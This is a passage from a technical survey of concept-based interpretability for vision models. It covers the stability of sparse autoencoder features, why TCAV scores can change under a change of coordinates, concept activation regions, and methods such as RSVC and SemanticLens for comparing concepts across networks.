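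The features that rarely reappeared also mattered less. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or the model's predictions, even when Gerasimov and colleagues removed four times as many of them as stable features. Many responded to spelling fragments, such as words that start with "Tro". The unstable features were more reproducible as a group than individually, because their vectors from different seeds spanned much the same region of activation space. This resembles the second factorisation example, in which two pairs of concepts describe the same activations. Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with artificial data but don't claim it explains every unstable feature.

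They also trained SAEs on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing. Few features were stable across seeds, but many features still received explanations that scored well in the automatic test. A convincing explanation of a feature is therefore weak evidence that the network uses the concept it describes.

Choi and colleagues provide figures for image models. They trained SAEs with three seeds on the penultimate layers of two vision transformers: CLIP, which learned to match images with captions, and DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. After matching the features, they computed the average similarity of the paired vectors and the average correlation of their coefficients across images. These are the results for TopK SAEs with 32 active features:

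| Features | CLIP, vectors | CLIP, coefficients | DINOv2, vectors | DINOv2, coefficients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3,072 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| 6,144 | 0.73 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| 12,288 | 0.48 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0.37 |

Agreement falls sharply as the dictionary grows, and Paulo and Belrose found the same for language models. Some of the fall for DINOv2 may come from features that never became active. The largest dictionaries had about 1,300 of these on average.

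The most stable type of SAE varied with the model and the number of active features. On GPT-2, at a similar number of active features, SAEs with the penalty were much more stable than TopK SAEs, with 81% of their features reappearing almost every time. However, they reconstructed the activations less well. On CLIP, with 3,072 features, TopK SAEs agreed better at about 32 active features (0.80 against 0.74), while SAEs with the penalty agreed better at about 128 (0.77 against 0.65).

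### Attempts to make dictionaries agree

*Archetypal SAE* (2025) found that older factorisation methods were more stable than SAEs but worse at reconstructing the activations. To make SAEs more stable, it proposed restricting each dictionary vector to a weighted average of real activations.

In *Ablating Archetypes*, Brzozowski and Chung (2026) argue that the reported improvement came from starting the archetypal SAEs in every run with the same dictionary, which made them agree perfectly before training began. When ordinary SAEs were given the same shared start on DINOv2 activations, the average distance between matched vectors (1 minus their similarity) was 0.068, compared with 0.243 for archetypal SAEs and 0.433 for ordinary SAEs with random starts. Brzozowski and Chung also gave archetypal SAEs random starts on Pythia-160M, and these converged more slowly than ordinary ones. They tested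 only one class of images and one layer of a language model, so the archetypal restriction might still help in other settings. But agreement between runs that start from the same dictionary is very weak evidence that the concepts are really in the network.

Choi and colleagues' method, ConSDL, starts from different random dictionaries. It searches for the best coefficients for each input instead of having the encoder calculate them in one quick step, and it penalises near-duplicate features that are active together. With 12,288 features and about 35 active, the similarity of matched vectors rose from 0.48 to 0.64 on CLIP and from 0.50 to 0.75 on DINOv2. However, training is slower, and the matched vectors still differ considerably.

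Vector similarity alone can also be misleading. Another method, MP-SAE, reached a vector similarity of 0.69 on CLIP, but its coefficients had a correlation of only 0.27, and about a fifth of its vectors were duplicates.

These results set a baseline for comparing networks. Two SAEs trained on network A with different seeds might share no more than 40% of their concepts, so finding counterparts in network B for 40% of A's concepts would not by itself show that the networks differ. A sensible comparison would therefore train at least two SAEs per network and check whether SAEs from different networks agree less than SAEs from the same network.

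### Building the concepts into the model

Most discovery methods analyse a trained network without changing it, so they have to estimate how much each concept matters. An SAE also leaves a reconstruction error, which may contain part of what the network uses. *FaCT* (Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues, 2025) avoids both problems by making the concepts part of the model. It inserts an SAE into a layer and passes only the SAE's reconstruction to the head, so the prediction depends entirely on the concept coefficients.

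The rest of the network is a special type called B-cos. Its layers have no constant terms, and each unit multiplies the usual weighted sum by a factor that depends on how well the input aligns with the unit's weights. For any particular image, the whole head then amounts to a weighted sum of the concept coefficients:

$$\text{logit}_c = \sum_k \text{contribution}_k^c \qquad\qquad \text{contribution}_k^c = \sum_p \tilde{w}_{k,p}\, u_{k,p}$$

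Here $u_{k,p}$ is the coefficient of concept $k$ at position $p$ in the image, and $\tilde{w}_{k,p}$ is its weight for class $c$. In one example, a "yellow" concept at an early layer contributes 4.3% of the "school bus" logit. The concepts at a late layer, such as wheels, also add up to the whole logit, so percentages from the two layers can't be added together.

The weights depend on the image, so an exact split doesn't predict what would happen without a concept. An exact split also isn't unique. For example, a logit of $a_1 a_2$ equals 2 when the activations are (1, 2). That 2 can be written as $2 \times 1 + 0 \times 2$, which gives all the credit to the first activation, or as $1 \times 1 + 0.5 \times 2$, which divides the credit equally. FaCT uses the split that follows from the B-cos design, and whether that split is informative has to be tested.

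Parchami-Araghi and colleagues deleted concepts in order of contribution, using eight images from each of 50 classes. The logit and the accuracy fell faster than when they ordered the concepts by gradients or by CRAFT's importance measure. This held even when they kept the few concepts that were active in every image. The comparison with CRAFT's measure was somewhat uneven, because measuring thousands of concepts took so much computation that the researchers had to use far fewer samples than CRAFT normally uses.

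### What the consistency score compares

To check whether each concept responds to the same kind of thing in different images, Parchami-Araghi and colleagues use DINOv2 as an outside judge. DINOv2 assigns every position in an image a vector that describes its content. For each image $I$, they average these vectors, weighted by the concept's heatmap, to get a single vector $E_k(I)$ for what the concept responded to. They then compare these vectors across pairs of images:

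$$\text{consistency}_k = \sum_{I \neq J} s_I\, s_J \cos\big(E_k(I), E_k(J)\big)$$

The weights $s_I$ add up to 1 and are larger for images in which the concept is more active. The C²-score is the average consistency of all the concepts minus the consistency of random heatmaps. Images of one class look alike, so even random heatmaps scored about 0.40 within a class, but only 0.0005 across all of ImageNet. Without the subtraction, concepts found separately for each class would have an unfair advantage.

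At the third of DenseNet-121's four blocks, FaCT's concepts scored 0.39, compared with 0.11 for the B-cos network's own channels. In a study with 38 people, every participant's ratings of the concepts' interpretability correlated positively with the score, and the correlation was above 0.7 for 20 of them. The method also worked at several layers of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer, and ImageNet accuracy fell by less than three percentage points in the selected models.

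These results show that the same procedure can produce coherent concepts in quite different architectures. Using DINOv2 to score every model's concepts also makes the scores more comparable than scores computed in each network's own activation space, although a concept that DINOv2 can't distinguish would score badly whichever model it came from. But the score only measures whether a concept is coherent within one model, so two models could both score 0.39 without sharing any concepts.

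Each layer of each model has its own SAE, so concept numbers don't correspond from one SAE to another. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues report seeing many of the same concepts across architectures, but their agreement figures, 0.76 at an early layer and 0.70 at a late one, come from SAEs with different numbers of active features, all trained on a single DenseNet-121. These figures don't measure agreement between seeds or between models. Dictionaries trained on several networks together are meant to provide this correspondence.

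FaCT also can't explain a standard ResNet-50 that someone already uses, because it requires a B-cos network with an SAE inside.

Even for two FaCT models, the size of a contribution depends on how finely each dictionary divides concepts. Choi and colleagues found that a single "golden retriever" feature in a small ConSDL dictionary corresponded to six features in a larger one, for details such as fur, tails and muzzles. FaCT's dictionaries also differ in size, with 16,384 concepts (16 active at each position) for the last block of ResNet-50 and 8,192 (32 active) for the last block of the vision transformer. Suppose wheels contribute 2 to the "school bus" logit in both models, but one dictionary has a single wheel concept and the other has separate concepts for tyres and hubcaps, which contribute 1 each. Comparing the largest wheel-related concept in each model would make the second model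 wrongly appear to rely on wheels half as much.

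## Comparing TCAV scores between two networks

He and colleagues scored the same textures in three convolutional networks that had learned from ImageNet: GoogLeNet, ResNet50V2 and MobileNetV2. They used both ordinary TCAV and GCAV, their method for combining the layers. These are the scores for "zebra", averaged over each network's layers, with the standard deviation across layers in brackets:

| Concept | Method | GoogLeNet | ResNet50V2 | MobileNetV2 |
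|---|---|---|---|---|
| striped | TCAV | 0.783 (0.185) | 0.593 (0.073) | 0.601 (0.145) |
| striped | GCAV | 0.699 (0.042) | 0.597 (0.050) | 0.600 (0.017) |
| zigzagged | TCAV | 0.647 (0.232) | 0.578 (0.051) | 0.618 (0.095) |
| zigzagged | GCAV | 0.503 (0.027) | 0.597 (0.049) | 0.628 (0.031) |

He et al. think such differences probably reflect the features each architecture prioritises. If so, GoogLeNet relies more on stripes than the other two networks do, and MobileNetV2 responds slightly more to zigzags than to stripes.

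The gap of 0.19 between the TCAV scores of GoogLeNet and ResNet50V2 is about as large as the standard deviation across GoogLeNet's layers. The gap also depends on the method. GCAV roughly halves it for "striped", and for "zigzagged" GCAV moves GoogLeNet from the highest score of the three networks to the lowest.

Showing that GoogLeNet relies more on stripes would take more than steadier average TCAV scores. The score would also have to depend only on what a network computes, not on how it represents its intermediate results, and a step towards "striped" would have to mean the same change in both networks.

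### One network in two sets of coordinates

The simplest test of a comparison method is to compare a network with a disguised copy of itself. Let network A have activations $f_A(x)$ at the chosen layer, followed by the head $h_A$. To make network B, multiply the activations by any invertible matrix $M$ and let the head undo the change:

$$f_B(x) = M f_A(x) \qquad\qquad h_B(a) = h_A(M^{-1}a)$$

A and B give the same logits for every image, so they rely on stripes to the same extent. If the gradient of the "zebra" logit is $g$ in A, then by the chain rule it is $M^{-\top}g$ in B, where $M^{-\top}$ is the inverse of the transpose of $M$.

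A mean-difference CAV passes the test. The average activations of the striped and random examples are both multiplied by $M$, so the CAV changes from $v$ to $Mv$, and the sensitivity is

$$(M^{-\top}g)\cdot(Mv) = g^\top M^{-1}Mv = g\cdot v$$

Every sensitivity keeps its value until the user rescales the CAV to length 1, which divides all of B's sensitivities by the same positive number. This changes their size but not their signs, so the TCAV score stays the same.

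A classifier CAV can fail. Suppose that logistic regression with no penalty on large weights finds the weights $w$ in A. In B, the weights $M^{-\top}w$ make exactly the same predictions, because $(M^{-\top}w)\cdot(Ma) = w\cdot a$, so they are the best fit there. (Pahde and colleagues prove this for a change of scale along one axis, and the same argument covers any $M$.) The sensitivity becomes

$$(M^{-\top}g)\cdot(M^{-\top}w) = g^\top (M^\top M)^{-1} w$$

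This equals $g\cdot w$ for all gradients and weights only if $M^\top M$ is the identity matrix, so $M$ must be a rotation or a reflection. If $M$ also multiplies all activations by the same number, the sensitivities change in size but keep their signs. Any other $M$ can change the signs too.

The difference comes from the units. The gradient and the classifier's weights are both rates per unit of activation, so both shrink when an activation is rescaled to larger numbers. The mean difference is an amount of activation, so it grows. The product of the gradient and the classifier's weights therefore depends on the units, while the product of the gradient and the mean difference does not, just as a bill is the same whether goods are priced and weighed in grams or kilograms.

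In a network with ReLUs, such a copy is easy to make. Multiplying a unit's incoming weights and constant by 10 makes its output 10 times as large, and dividing its outgoing weights by 10 restores the logits. Suppose that a layer has two units, that the gradient of the "zebra" logit is $(1, -0.5)$ for every zebra photograph, and that both kinds of CAV are $(1, 1)$. Changing the first unit in this way gives network B:

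| | Network A | Network B |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | (1, −0.5) | (0.1, −0.5) |
| Classifier CAV | (1, 1) | (0.1, 1) |
| Sensitivity with the classifier CAV | 0.5 | −0.49 |
| TCAV score with the classifier CAV | 1 | 0 |
| Mean-difference CAV | (1, 1) | (10, 1) |
| Sensitivity with the mean difference | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| TCAV score with the mean difference | 1 | 1 |

With the classifier CAV, stripes seem to raise the "zebra" logit in A and lower it in B, although the two networks give the same output for every image. The mean difference gives the right TCAV score, but the usual rescaling to length 1 would turn the sensitivities into 0.35 and 0.05, and a user who compared them would conclude that A was seven times as sensitive to stripes as B.

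Most CAVs come from SVMs or from classifiers that penalize large weights, so they don't follow the formula exactly. They still depend on the scale of each activation, because the scale determines how large a weight the classifier needs. A method that finds a difference between a network and a copy with only its coordinates changed can't be trusted to compare GoogLeNet with ResNet50V2, which differ by much more than that.

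### Repairing a classifier CAV

A user who wants to keep the classifier can remove differences of scale by first standardising the activations, dividing each one by its standard deviation over a fixed set of images. The user then has to convert the classifier's direction back to the original layer. If $s_i$ is the standard deviation of activation $i$ and $u_i$ is the classifier's weight for the standardised activation, the converted direction has entries $s_i u_i$. Using $u_i/s_i$ instead gives the weights of an equivalent classifier for the original activations, which brings back the scale problem.

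In the example, suppose the standard deviations are 1 and 1 in A, and therefore 10 and 1 in B. The standardised weights are (1, 1) in both networks. Multiplying these weights by the standard deviations gives (10, 1) in B and a sensitivity of 0.5, the same as in A. Dividing them by the standard deviations instead gives (0.1, 1) in B and a sensitivity of −0.49.

Standardising does not undo a matrix that mixes activations, and it leaves the distractors in place. At the last convolutional layer of VGG16, Pahde and colleagues found that scaling the activations brought classifier CAVs closer to the true concept direction, but not as close as the mean difference. For comparisons between networks, the mean difference is the better default, as long as the concept images and the negatives don't differ in some other way, as the necktie images did in hair colour.

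Sensitivities can also change when a network's logits change but its probabilities do not. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits, so subtracting the first activation from every logit leaves them unchanged. In network A, this subtraction changes the gradient of the "zebra" logit from (1, −0.5) to (0, −0.5), and the sensitivity along (1, 1) from 0.5 to −0.5. Ordinary training probably keeps terms shared by all the logits small, but a user can remove them completely by subtracting the average of all the logits from the "zebra" logit before taking the gradient.

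### Regions instead of directions

*Concept Activation Regions* (Crabbé and van der Schaar, 2022) drops the assumption that a concept must be a direction. In the paper's example, the activations for tigers, zebras, lions and cows form four clusters at the corners of a square. If tigers and zebras occupy opposite corners, no straight line can separate the striped animals from the others, even though the network easily distinguishes all four classes. A CAV would fit poorly, and a user might wrongly conclude that the network had not learned about stripes.

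They represent the concept as a region of activation space, which can consist of several separate parts. A function called a kernel, $\kappa$, measures how close two points are. The concept density at a point $a$ is its average closeness to the $n$ concept examples $p_i$ minus its average closeness to the $n$ negative examples $q_i$:

$$\rho(a) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(a, p_i) - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \kappa(a, q_i)$$

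In practice, an SVM with the same kernel determines the region's boundary. The TCAR score is the fraction of a class's images whose activations fall inside the region.

Crabbé and van der Schaar also ask what happens when someone transforms the layer and lets the head undo the change. They prove that their explanations stay the same under any isometry, a transformation that preserves all distances, provided that the kernel depends only on distance. Combined with the calculations above, this gives:

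| Change to the layer, undone in the head | TCAV score, mean difference | TCAV score, logistic regression without penalty | TCAR score, distance-based kernel |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation, reflection or shift | same | same | same |
| One scale factor for all activations | same | same | can change unless the kernel's width is rescaled too |
| A different scale factor for each activation | same | can change | can change |
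| Any other invertible linear map | same | can change | can change |

Swapping two activations is a reflection, which is an isometry, so all three methods can handle it. The factor of 10 in the example is not an isometry, because it stretches distances along one axis. Regions can represent concepts that a straight line can't separate, but they handle fewer changes of coordinates than a mean-difference CAV does.

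The TCAR score also measures something different from the TCAV score, because it doesn't use the head. Crabbé and van der Schaar checked it against the true share of each class's images that show the concept, according to human labels. The correlation was 1.00 for handwritten digits, 0.99 for heartbeat recordings and 0.86 for birds, compared with 0.60, 0.74 and 0.52 for TCAV. They count this in favour of TCAR, and it does show that the regions locate concepts well. But nearly all zebras are striped, so the TCAR score for "striped" and "zebra" should be close to 1 in any layer that represents stripes, even if the rest of the network doesn't use them. Two networks with the same TCAR score might therefore use the concept very differently.

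Crabbé and van der Schaar define a sensitivity that involves the head. It replaces the CAV with the direction in which the concept density rises fastest at each image. That direction is also a gradient, so multiplying it by the gradient of the logit again gives a product of two rates.

### Layers without counterparts

Even a method that passes the copy test requires a choice of which layers to compare. GoogLeNet and a vision transformer have no layers in common, and layers at the same relative depth may be at different stages of processing.

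In *From Colors to Classes*, Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) examined what units respond to in 12 layers of each of four vision transformers and in five layers of ResNet-50. For each unit, they took the images that activated it most and used CLIP to find the best description among 20,000 common English words. They kept the units whose descriptions fitted better than average for their layer and sorted those descriptions into categories, such as colours, textures and objects.

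The order was broadly the same in ResNet-50 and the transformers. Colours dominated the first layers, textures were most prominent around the middle, and objects and natural things became dominant towards the end. In the middle layers, however, ResNet-50 had a larger share of units for textures and patterns, while the transformers had a larger share for objects and natural things. "Striped" is a texture, so a test halfway through both networks could compare a ResNet-50 layer that is still processing textures with a transformer layer that has partly shifted to objects and natural things.

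The architecture may not be the whole reason, because each transformer also differed from ResNet-50 in its training data, its training method or both. The four transformers also differed from one another, although they share one design. In the one trained to fill in hidden parts of images, almost half of the labelled units in the middle layers responded to textures, more than in the others. Layer 6 of one transformer is therefore not necessarily equivalent to layer 6 of another. After three of the transformers were fine-tuned to classify blood cells, a larger share of their units responded to colours and textures and a smaller share to objects.

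These labels describe what activates a unit but don't show what the "zebra" logit depends on, and they miss any concept spread over many units. They are still reason enough to consider a comparison at one matched depth risky. Kondapaneni and colleagues match layers between networks before comparing their concepts, but a layer may have no good match, as Raghu and colleagues found for the later part of a vision transformer.

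### Grids, tokens and position

A step towards "striped" also has to take place somewhere in the image. Like the "dark borders" CAV in the melanoma study, a CAV fitted to a flattened grid can depend on position and mean "stripes on the left" rather than "stripes". Nicolson and colleagues call such a CAV spatially dependent. To detect the problem, they reshape the CAV into the layer's grid and compute its length at each position:

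$$S_{ij} = \|v_{ij}\|$$

Here $v_{ij}$ holds the CAV's entries for all channels at row $i$ and column $j$. Where this spatial norm is close to zero, the gradient at that position has almost no effect on the sensitivity.

When the examples showed the concept anywhere in the image, the average norms were roughly even across the image. When the concept appeared only on the left, the norms were concentrated there. Nicolson and colleagues then trained a network on classes such as "striped triangles on the left". For this class, the CAVs for stripes and triangles on the left gave high TCAV scores, while those for the right often gave scores no different from the null score. Location-specific CAVs can therefore help test whether a network treats a concept differently in different places. When two networks are compared, however, the same photographs can define "stripes in the centre" in one and "stripes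 anywhere" in the other.

Nicolson and colleagues report some preliminary evidence that spatially dependent CAVs also exist in transformers, although they can't use spatial norms to check for them. A transformer's patch tokens start out with positions, but self-attention can move information between them, and the class token has no position. A user can therefore inspect the ResNet's CAV for spatial dependence but not the transformer's.

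After the last block of a standard ViT, the classifier uses only the class token, so the gradient with respect to the patch tokens is zero. A CAV fitted to the patch tokens at that layer therefore gives a sensitivity of zero for every image, and a TCAV score of 0, however much the network uses stripes.

To reduce the dependence on position, one can average a convolutional layer's activations over all positions, fit the CAV to the averages, and add the same vector at every position when computing the sensitivity. In a transformer, one can do the same with the patch tokens at some layer before the last. Using the class token instead is simpler, but it tests a different change, because it alters the network's summary of the image and leaves the patches unchanged.

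### Accuracy, null scores and size

A poor CAV makes a network look less sensitive to a concept than it is. If a "striped" classifier is 95% accurate in one network and 60% accurate in another, the second CAV is mostly noise, and its scores will tend to average out near 0.5. A gap such as 0.78 versus 0.59 could arise this way even if both networks used stripes equally, so a comparison should report the classifiers' accuracies alongside the TCAV scores.

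Classifier accuracies must also be compared carefully, because layers differ in size. Crabbé and van der Schaar found that linear classifiers did worst, relative to concept activation regions, in the later and smaller layers. A flattened ViT-Base layer has about 74 times as many numbers as the pooled layer of ResNet-50, so separating the images used to fit the classifier is even weaker evidence there that the network represents the concept. Only accuracy on new images is comparable, and low accuracy does not prove that a network lacks the concept, since the concept's examples may form several clusters.

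Null scores can also differ between networks. Their average is usually near 0.5, but their spread depends on how much the gradients vary between images. If the gradients for the zebra photographs point in almost the same direction, as happens in the last layers, nearly every random CAV scores close to 0 or 1. If the gradients point in many directions, random CAVs mostly score close to 0.5. A score of 0.78 would be unremarkable in the first case and very unusual in the second. Reporting the fraction of null scores below the concept's score at each layer is therefore more informative than subtracting 0.5.

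Counting signs also discards the size of the effect, which is what most people mean by "relies more". The calculation for the disguised copy suggests a better measure. The mean difference that has not been rescaled to length 1, $d = \bar{a}_C - \bar{a}_N$, always represents the same step, from the average negative example to the average striped one, and its sensitivity doesn't depend on the coordinates. The effect size is then

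$$E = \frac{1}{\sigma}\cdot\text{average over the zebra images of } \left(g(x)\cdot d\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the "zebra" logit over a fixed set of images. Dividing by $\sigma$ matters because one network may simply produce larger logits than another. In the worked example, A and B get the same $E$. A full step of $d$ may be too long for the gradient to predict its effect, so it is worth also adding $d$ to the activations and running the head again, in the spirit of Pfau and colleagues' finite-step test. That result doesn't depend on the coordinates either.

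### Stable scores across datasets

The most encouraging evidence for comparing scores comes from Schwinghammer, Schmalwasser and colleagues, in *Generalizability of Concept Knowledge in Machine Learning Using TCAV Scores*. They trained 48 networks to distinguish melanomas from harmless moles, using 16 architectures and three collections of skin images. They tested eight concepts from a checklist that dermatologists use, such as irregular streaks, and fitted 20 classifiers per concept in each network. They then computed TCAV scores on images from all three collections to see whether a change of camera or hospital would affect the scores.

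They summarised these scores as concept detection scores. If a concept should count against a class, they subtracted its TCAV score from 1, so that 1 always means the network responds as a dermatologist would expect. They then averaged the results over the concepts and runs.

The combined scores hardly depended on which collection supplied the test images. For networks trained on the same collection, the median changed by 0.022 on average and by 0.054 at most. For a typical single network, the largest change was between 0.013 and 0.030, depending on the training collection and the type of score. Scores for some networks changed more, by up to 0.238. Schwinghammer and colleagues conclude that TCAV is a viable tool for this task even when the images come from a new source.

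Schwinghammer and colleagues compared each network with itself, keeping the layer, the head and the CAVs the same and changing only the images whose sensitivities they counted. Their result therefore need not conflict with that of Rahman and colleagues, who also studied melanoma but found that the rankings of seven concepts had a correlation of only 0.07 between different classifiers.

The choice of layer also made stability likely. The chosen layer was the first regularisation or flattening layer after the last convolution, with little of the network left after it. The gradient at that layer probably varies little between images, and it wouldn't vary at all if the remaining steps were all linear. Averaging over several concepts could also hide changes in opposite directions.

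All 16 architectures were built on VGG16, VGG19, Inception V3 or ResNet-50, so every network was convolutional. The study can't show whether scores carry over to a transformer, and it wasn't designed to compare architectures. Networks trained on the MSK collection consistently had the lowest median scores. They may have learned the concepts less well, since MSK was the smallest collection, with 1,847 images. But their CAVs may also have been less accurate, and the combined scores can't separate these explanations.

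So the study supports using new test images for an existing network. That is useful to a hospital that changes its camera, but it is a much easier problem than choosing between two networks.

### A protocol for comparing two networks

These steps add to the checks on the example images and the layers that a user should make for a single network:

1. Use the same class images for both networks, as well as the same probe set, and make sure that both networks classify the class images correctly.
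2. Choose the layers as for a single network, covering the same broad range of depth in both, and report how many layers each network lost because of inaccurate CAVs.
3. Treat position in the same way in both networks, for example by averaging over the grid or the patch tokens. Check that the gradient isn't zero for the tokens in use.
4. Use mean-difference CAVs for the main result. If a classifier CAV is also of interest, standardise the activations and convert the weights back by multiplying.
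5. Take the gradient of the same output in both networks, preferably the class logit minus the average logit.
6. Compute null scores separately for every layer, and report where the concept's score falls among them.
7. Report the effect size $E$ alongside the TCAV score.
8. Train several copies of each architecture if the conclusion is about architectures. A difference between one GoogLeNet and one ResNet may be no larger than the difference between two GoogLeNets.
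9. Test the whole procedure on a disguised copy. Multiply some ReLU units in one network by random positive numbers, divide their outgoing weights to compensate, and run everything again. Any difference from the original comes from the method.

The ninth step takes little effort and needs no new data. It would catch the classifier problem and mistakes in converting standardised weights. Passing it doesn't prove that a comparison is valid, because a disguised copy has the same layers and concepts as the original.

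Comparing TCAV scores is easiest to justify between a network and its fine-tuned version, because every layer has an obvious counterpart, although what the layer represents may have changed. It is harder to justify between two training runs of the same architecture, and hardest between a convolutional network and a transformer, where it is safer to compare the sign of an effect than its size.

| Result | What a user can reasonably claim |
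|---|---|
| In both networks, most layers score above nearly all the null scores | Moving towards these concept examples tends to raise the class logit in both networks |
| Most layers score above the null scores in one network and below them in the other, with accurate CAVs in both | The two networks respond to these examples in opposite directions at the layers tested |
| The score stands out from the null scores in only one network | There is evidence of a response in that network, and the test is inconclusive for the other |
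| Effect sizes differ by more than they do between copies of the same architecture | One network responds more strongly to these examples at the layers tested |
| Raw TCAV scores differ, such as 0.78 and 0.59 | Nothing yet about which network relies more on the concept |

Each of these claims is about how a network responds to a change in its activations. To claim that a network relies on stripes in real photographs, a user would also need to remove the stripes from some photographs and see whether the predictions change.

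For GoogLeNet, ResNet50V2 and MobileNetV2, the published averages suggest only that moving towards the striped examples raised the "zebra" logit somewhat more often than it lowered it. The range of scores He and colleagues report for GoogLeNet implies that at least one layer scored below 0.5, so even this did not hold at every layer.

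## Building a shared set of concepts for several networks

A user can fit a "striped" CAV in GoogLeNet and another in a vision transformer using the same photographs, but the procedure doesn't check that the two vectors represent the same concept. Several newer methods add this check by running the same inputs through two or more networks and using the paired activations to match concepts in a layer of one network to concepts in a layer of another.

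The concepts are still patterns in hidden layers, so much of the dependence described earlier remains. It helps to identify exactly what each method makes the networks share.

### Predicting one network's concepts from another's activations

Kondapaneni and colleagues call their method Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts (RSVC). They first run CRAFT's factorisation, $A \approx UW$, separately for each class in each network, with ten concepts per class. For ResNets, they average the activations over all positions. For ViTs, they use the class token, whose activations can be negative, so they allow negative numbers in the concept patterns $W$ and keep only the coefficients $U$ non-negative.

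The networks don't assign the same images to a class, so their patches differ. RSVC pools the patches, runs all of them through both networks and recomputes the coefficients with each network's concept patterns held fixed. Every concept in network 1 then has one coefficient per patch, and network 2 has a list of activations for the same patches. A linear regression looks for weights $B$ that predict the first from the second:

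$$\min_B \; \frac{1}{n}\|A_2 B - U_1\|^2 + \lambda\|B\|_1$$

The second term penalises the sum of the absolute weights. This drives most of them to zero, so each prediction uses only a few of network 2's activations. The similarity score for a concept is the correlation between its predicted and actual coefficients on new images. The score depends on the direction of prediction, because network 2's activations may predict a concept of network 1 well while the reverse prediction fails.

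Correlating the two networks' coefficients directly would be quicker, but the score would depend on how each factorisation divided features into concepts. Suppose network 1 has a single concept for dogs' ears and snouts, while network 2 has a separate concept for each. On four patches that show an ear, a snout, both and neither, network 1's coefficients are (1, 1, 2, 0). Network 2's are (1, 0, 1, 0) for ears and (0, 1, 1, 0) for snouts. Each of network 2's concepts has a correlation of only 0.71 with network 1's, but the sum of their coefficients equals network 1's coefficients exactly, so a regression on network 2's activations can give a correlation of 1.

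Some low scores may not matter to the predictions. To find out, Kondapaneni and colleagues use a replacement test:

1. Take network 1's coefficients and replace one concept's column with the values predicted from network 2.
2. Multiply by $W_1$ to rebuild network 1's activations, and run network 1's head on them.
3. Compare the logits and the predicted class with those obtained when the replacement column comes from network 1's own activations.

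The comparison in the third step removes errors that the regression makes even within one network. For concepts that mattered to network 1's predictions, the logits changed more when the correlation dropped more. The replacement had no effect for unimportant concepts.

The researchers also tested RSVC on a case with a known answer. They trained one ResNet-18 on bird photographs in which a small pink square usually marked the common eider, a sea duck, and another on photographs in which the square appeared at random. The second network's similarity to the first one's "pink square" concept was about zero, while its similarity to two other concepts of the same class was high. This is good evidence that RSVC can isolate a single difference. But the test worked because the second network's last layer no longer encoded the square. A network can also keep information that its classification head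 doesn't use, and RSVC would then report a high similarity.

### What RSVC found

For ResNet-50 and ViT-S, a small vision transformer of roughly equal accuracy, most concepts in the penultimate layers had a similarity above 0.6. A few had low similarity even though they mattered to the network that had them. ResNet-50 had a concept for hands lifting a barbell, but predictions of it from ViT-S's activations were too high for weight plates and too low for people and hands. ViT-S had a concept for mixed fruit, including strawberries, that ResNet-50's activations couldn't reproduce.

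Another comparison used two transformers of the same design, both fine-tuned on bird images. DINO had been pretrained on unlabelled images by matching different views of the same image, and MAE by filling in hidden parts. Their average similarity was 0.80. Two DINO networks fine-tuned with different random seeds reached 0.89, so the type of pretraining seems to account for part of the gap. However, 0.89 is a high baseline because those two networks started from the same pretrained weights. Two DINO networks trained separately from the beginning might well agree less.

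A high score also doesn't guarantee similar behaviour. In the replacement test, small drops in correlation changed predictions more for the DINO and MAE pair than similar drops did for the other pairs.

To compare many layers, Kondapaneni and colleagues used the faster method of correlating coefficients directly. Layers 0 to 25 of ResNet-50, about half of those they compared, were most similar to the first four of ViT-S's 12 blocks, which agrees with what Raghu and colleagues found without using concepts. DINO and MAE have the same architecture, with 12 layers each, but the first three layers of DINO resembled the first eight of MAE, so matching their layers by relative depth would have been wrong. In every pair of networks, similarity was highest in the early layers, fell with depth and rose slightly at the end.

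Increasing the number of concepts per class from 10 to 20 added a disproportionate number of dissimilar ones, so a user who chose 20 would conclude that the same two networks had less in common.

RSVC also shows why a user shouldn't judge the similarity of two concepts by looking at their top images, since they can share those images and have uncorrelated coefficients on all the others. The regression makes this more likely because squared errors are largest where coefficients are largest, so fitting the top images takes priority. Kondapaneni and colleagues therefore display the patches where the predicted coefficient is much too high or much too low.

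### Describing concepts with a third model

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) present SemanticLens in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. The method treats each neuron as a concept and describes it using only its top images, the ones that activate it most. It passes these images to a separate model, called a foundation model in the paper, which has usually been trained to match images with text. Because the same foundation model processes the images for every network, the descriptions of all the networks' neurons are in one space.

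For each neuron, the method takes the images that activate it most, typically 30, and crops them to the part that the neuron responded to. The foundation model $\mathcal{F}$ turns each crop into a vector, and the average of these vectors describes the neuron:

$$\vartheta_k = \frac{1}{|E_k|}\sum_{x \in E_k} \mathcal{F}(x)$$

Here $E_k$ is the set of crops for neuron $k$. The cosine similarity of two such vectors measures how alike two neurons are, whichever networks they come from. To compare whole layers, Dreyer and colleagues find the best match in network $N$ for each neuron in network $M$ and average the similarities:

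$$S_{M \to N} = \frac{1}{|M|}\sum_{k \in M} \max_{j \in N} \cos(\vartheta_k, \vartheta_j)$$

In one comparison of two ResNet-50s, the less extensively trained one had a "mop-like" concept that it used for both mops and the Komondor, a dog with a corded white coat, while the other had a concept specific to the dog. A user can search any network's neurons with a typed word such as "watermark", because the foundation model handles text.

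SemanticLens would pass part of the disguised-copy test. Multiplying a ReLU unit by 10 doesn't change which images activate it most, so its description stays the same. Mixing the units with a rotation would change the descriptions, because the method treats each unit as a concept.

The main drawback is that the method now depends on the foundation model. If that model places two properties close together, the method reports a match. Dreyer and colleagues point out that the stripes of a zebra and of a striped boarfish are semantically similar, but a network that distinguishes the animals may treat the two kinds of stripes very differently. They used a general model, Mobile-CLIP, for everyday photographs and a specialised one, WhyLesionCLIP, for skin lesions, where a general model might barely distinguish regular from irregular pigment.

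Two other details can favour some networks over others. The cropping method doesn't yet work for vision transformers, so an approximation replaces it there. The formula also takes a maximum over the neurons in $N$, and this maximum tends to rise with the number of neurons. A layer with 2,048 neurons offers more chances of a close match than one with 768, even if it has no more in common with $M$.

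### Training one dictionary on several networks

RSVC and SemanticLens find each network's concepts separately and then match them. In *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025) instead train the dictionaries of several networks together, so that each concept has the same index in every network.

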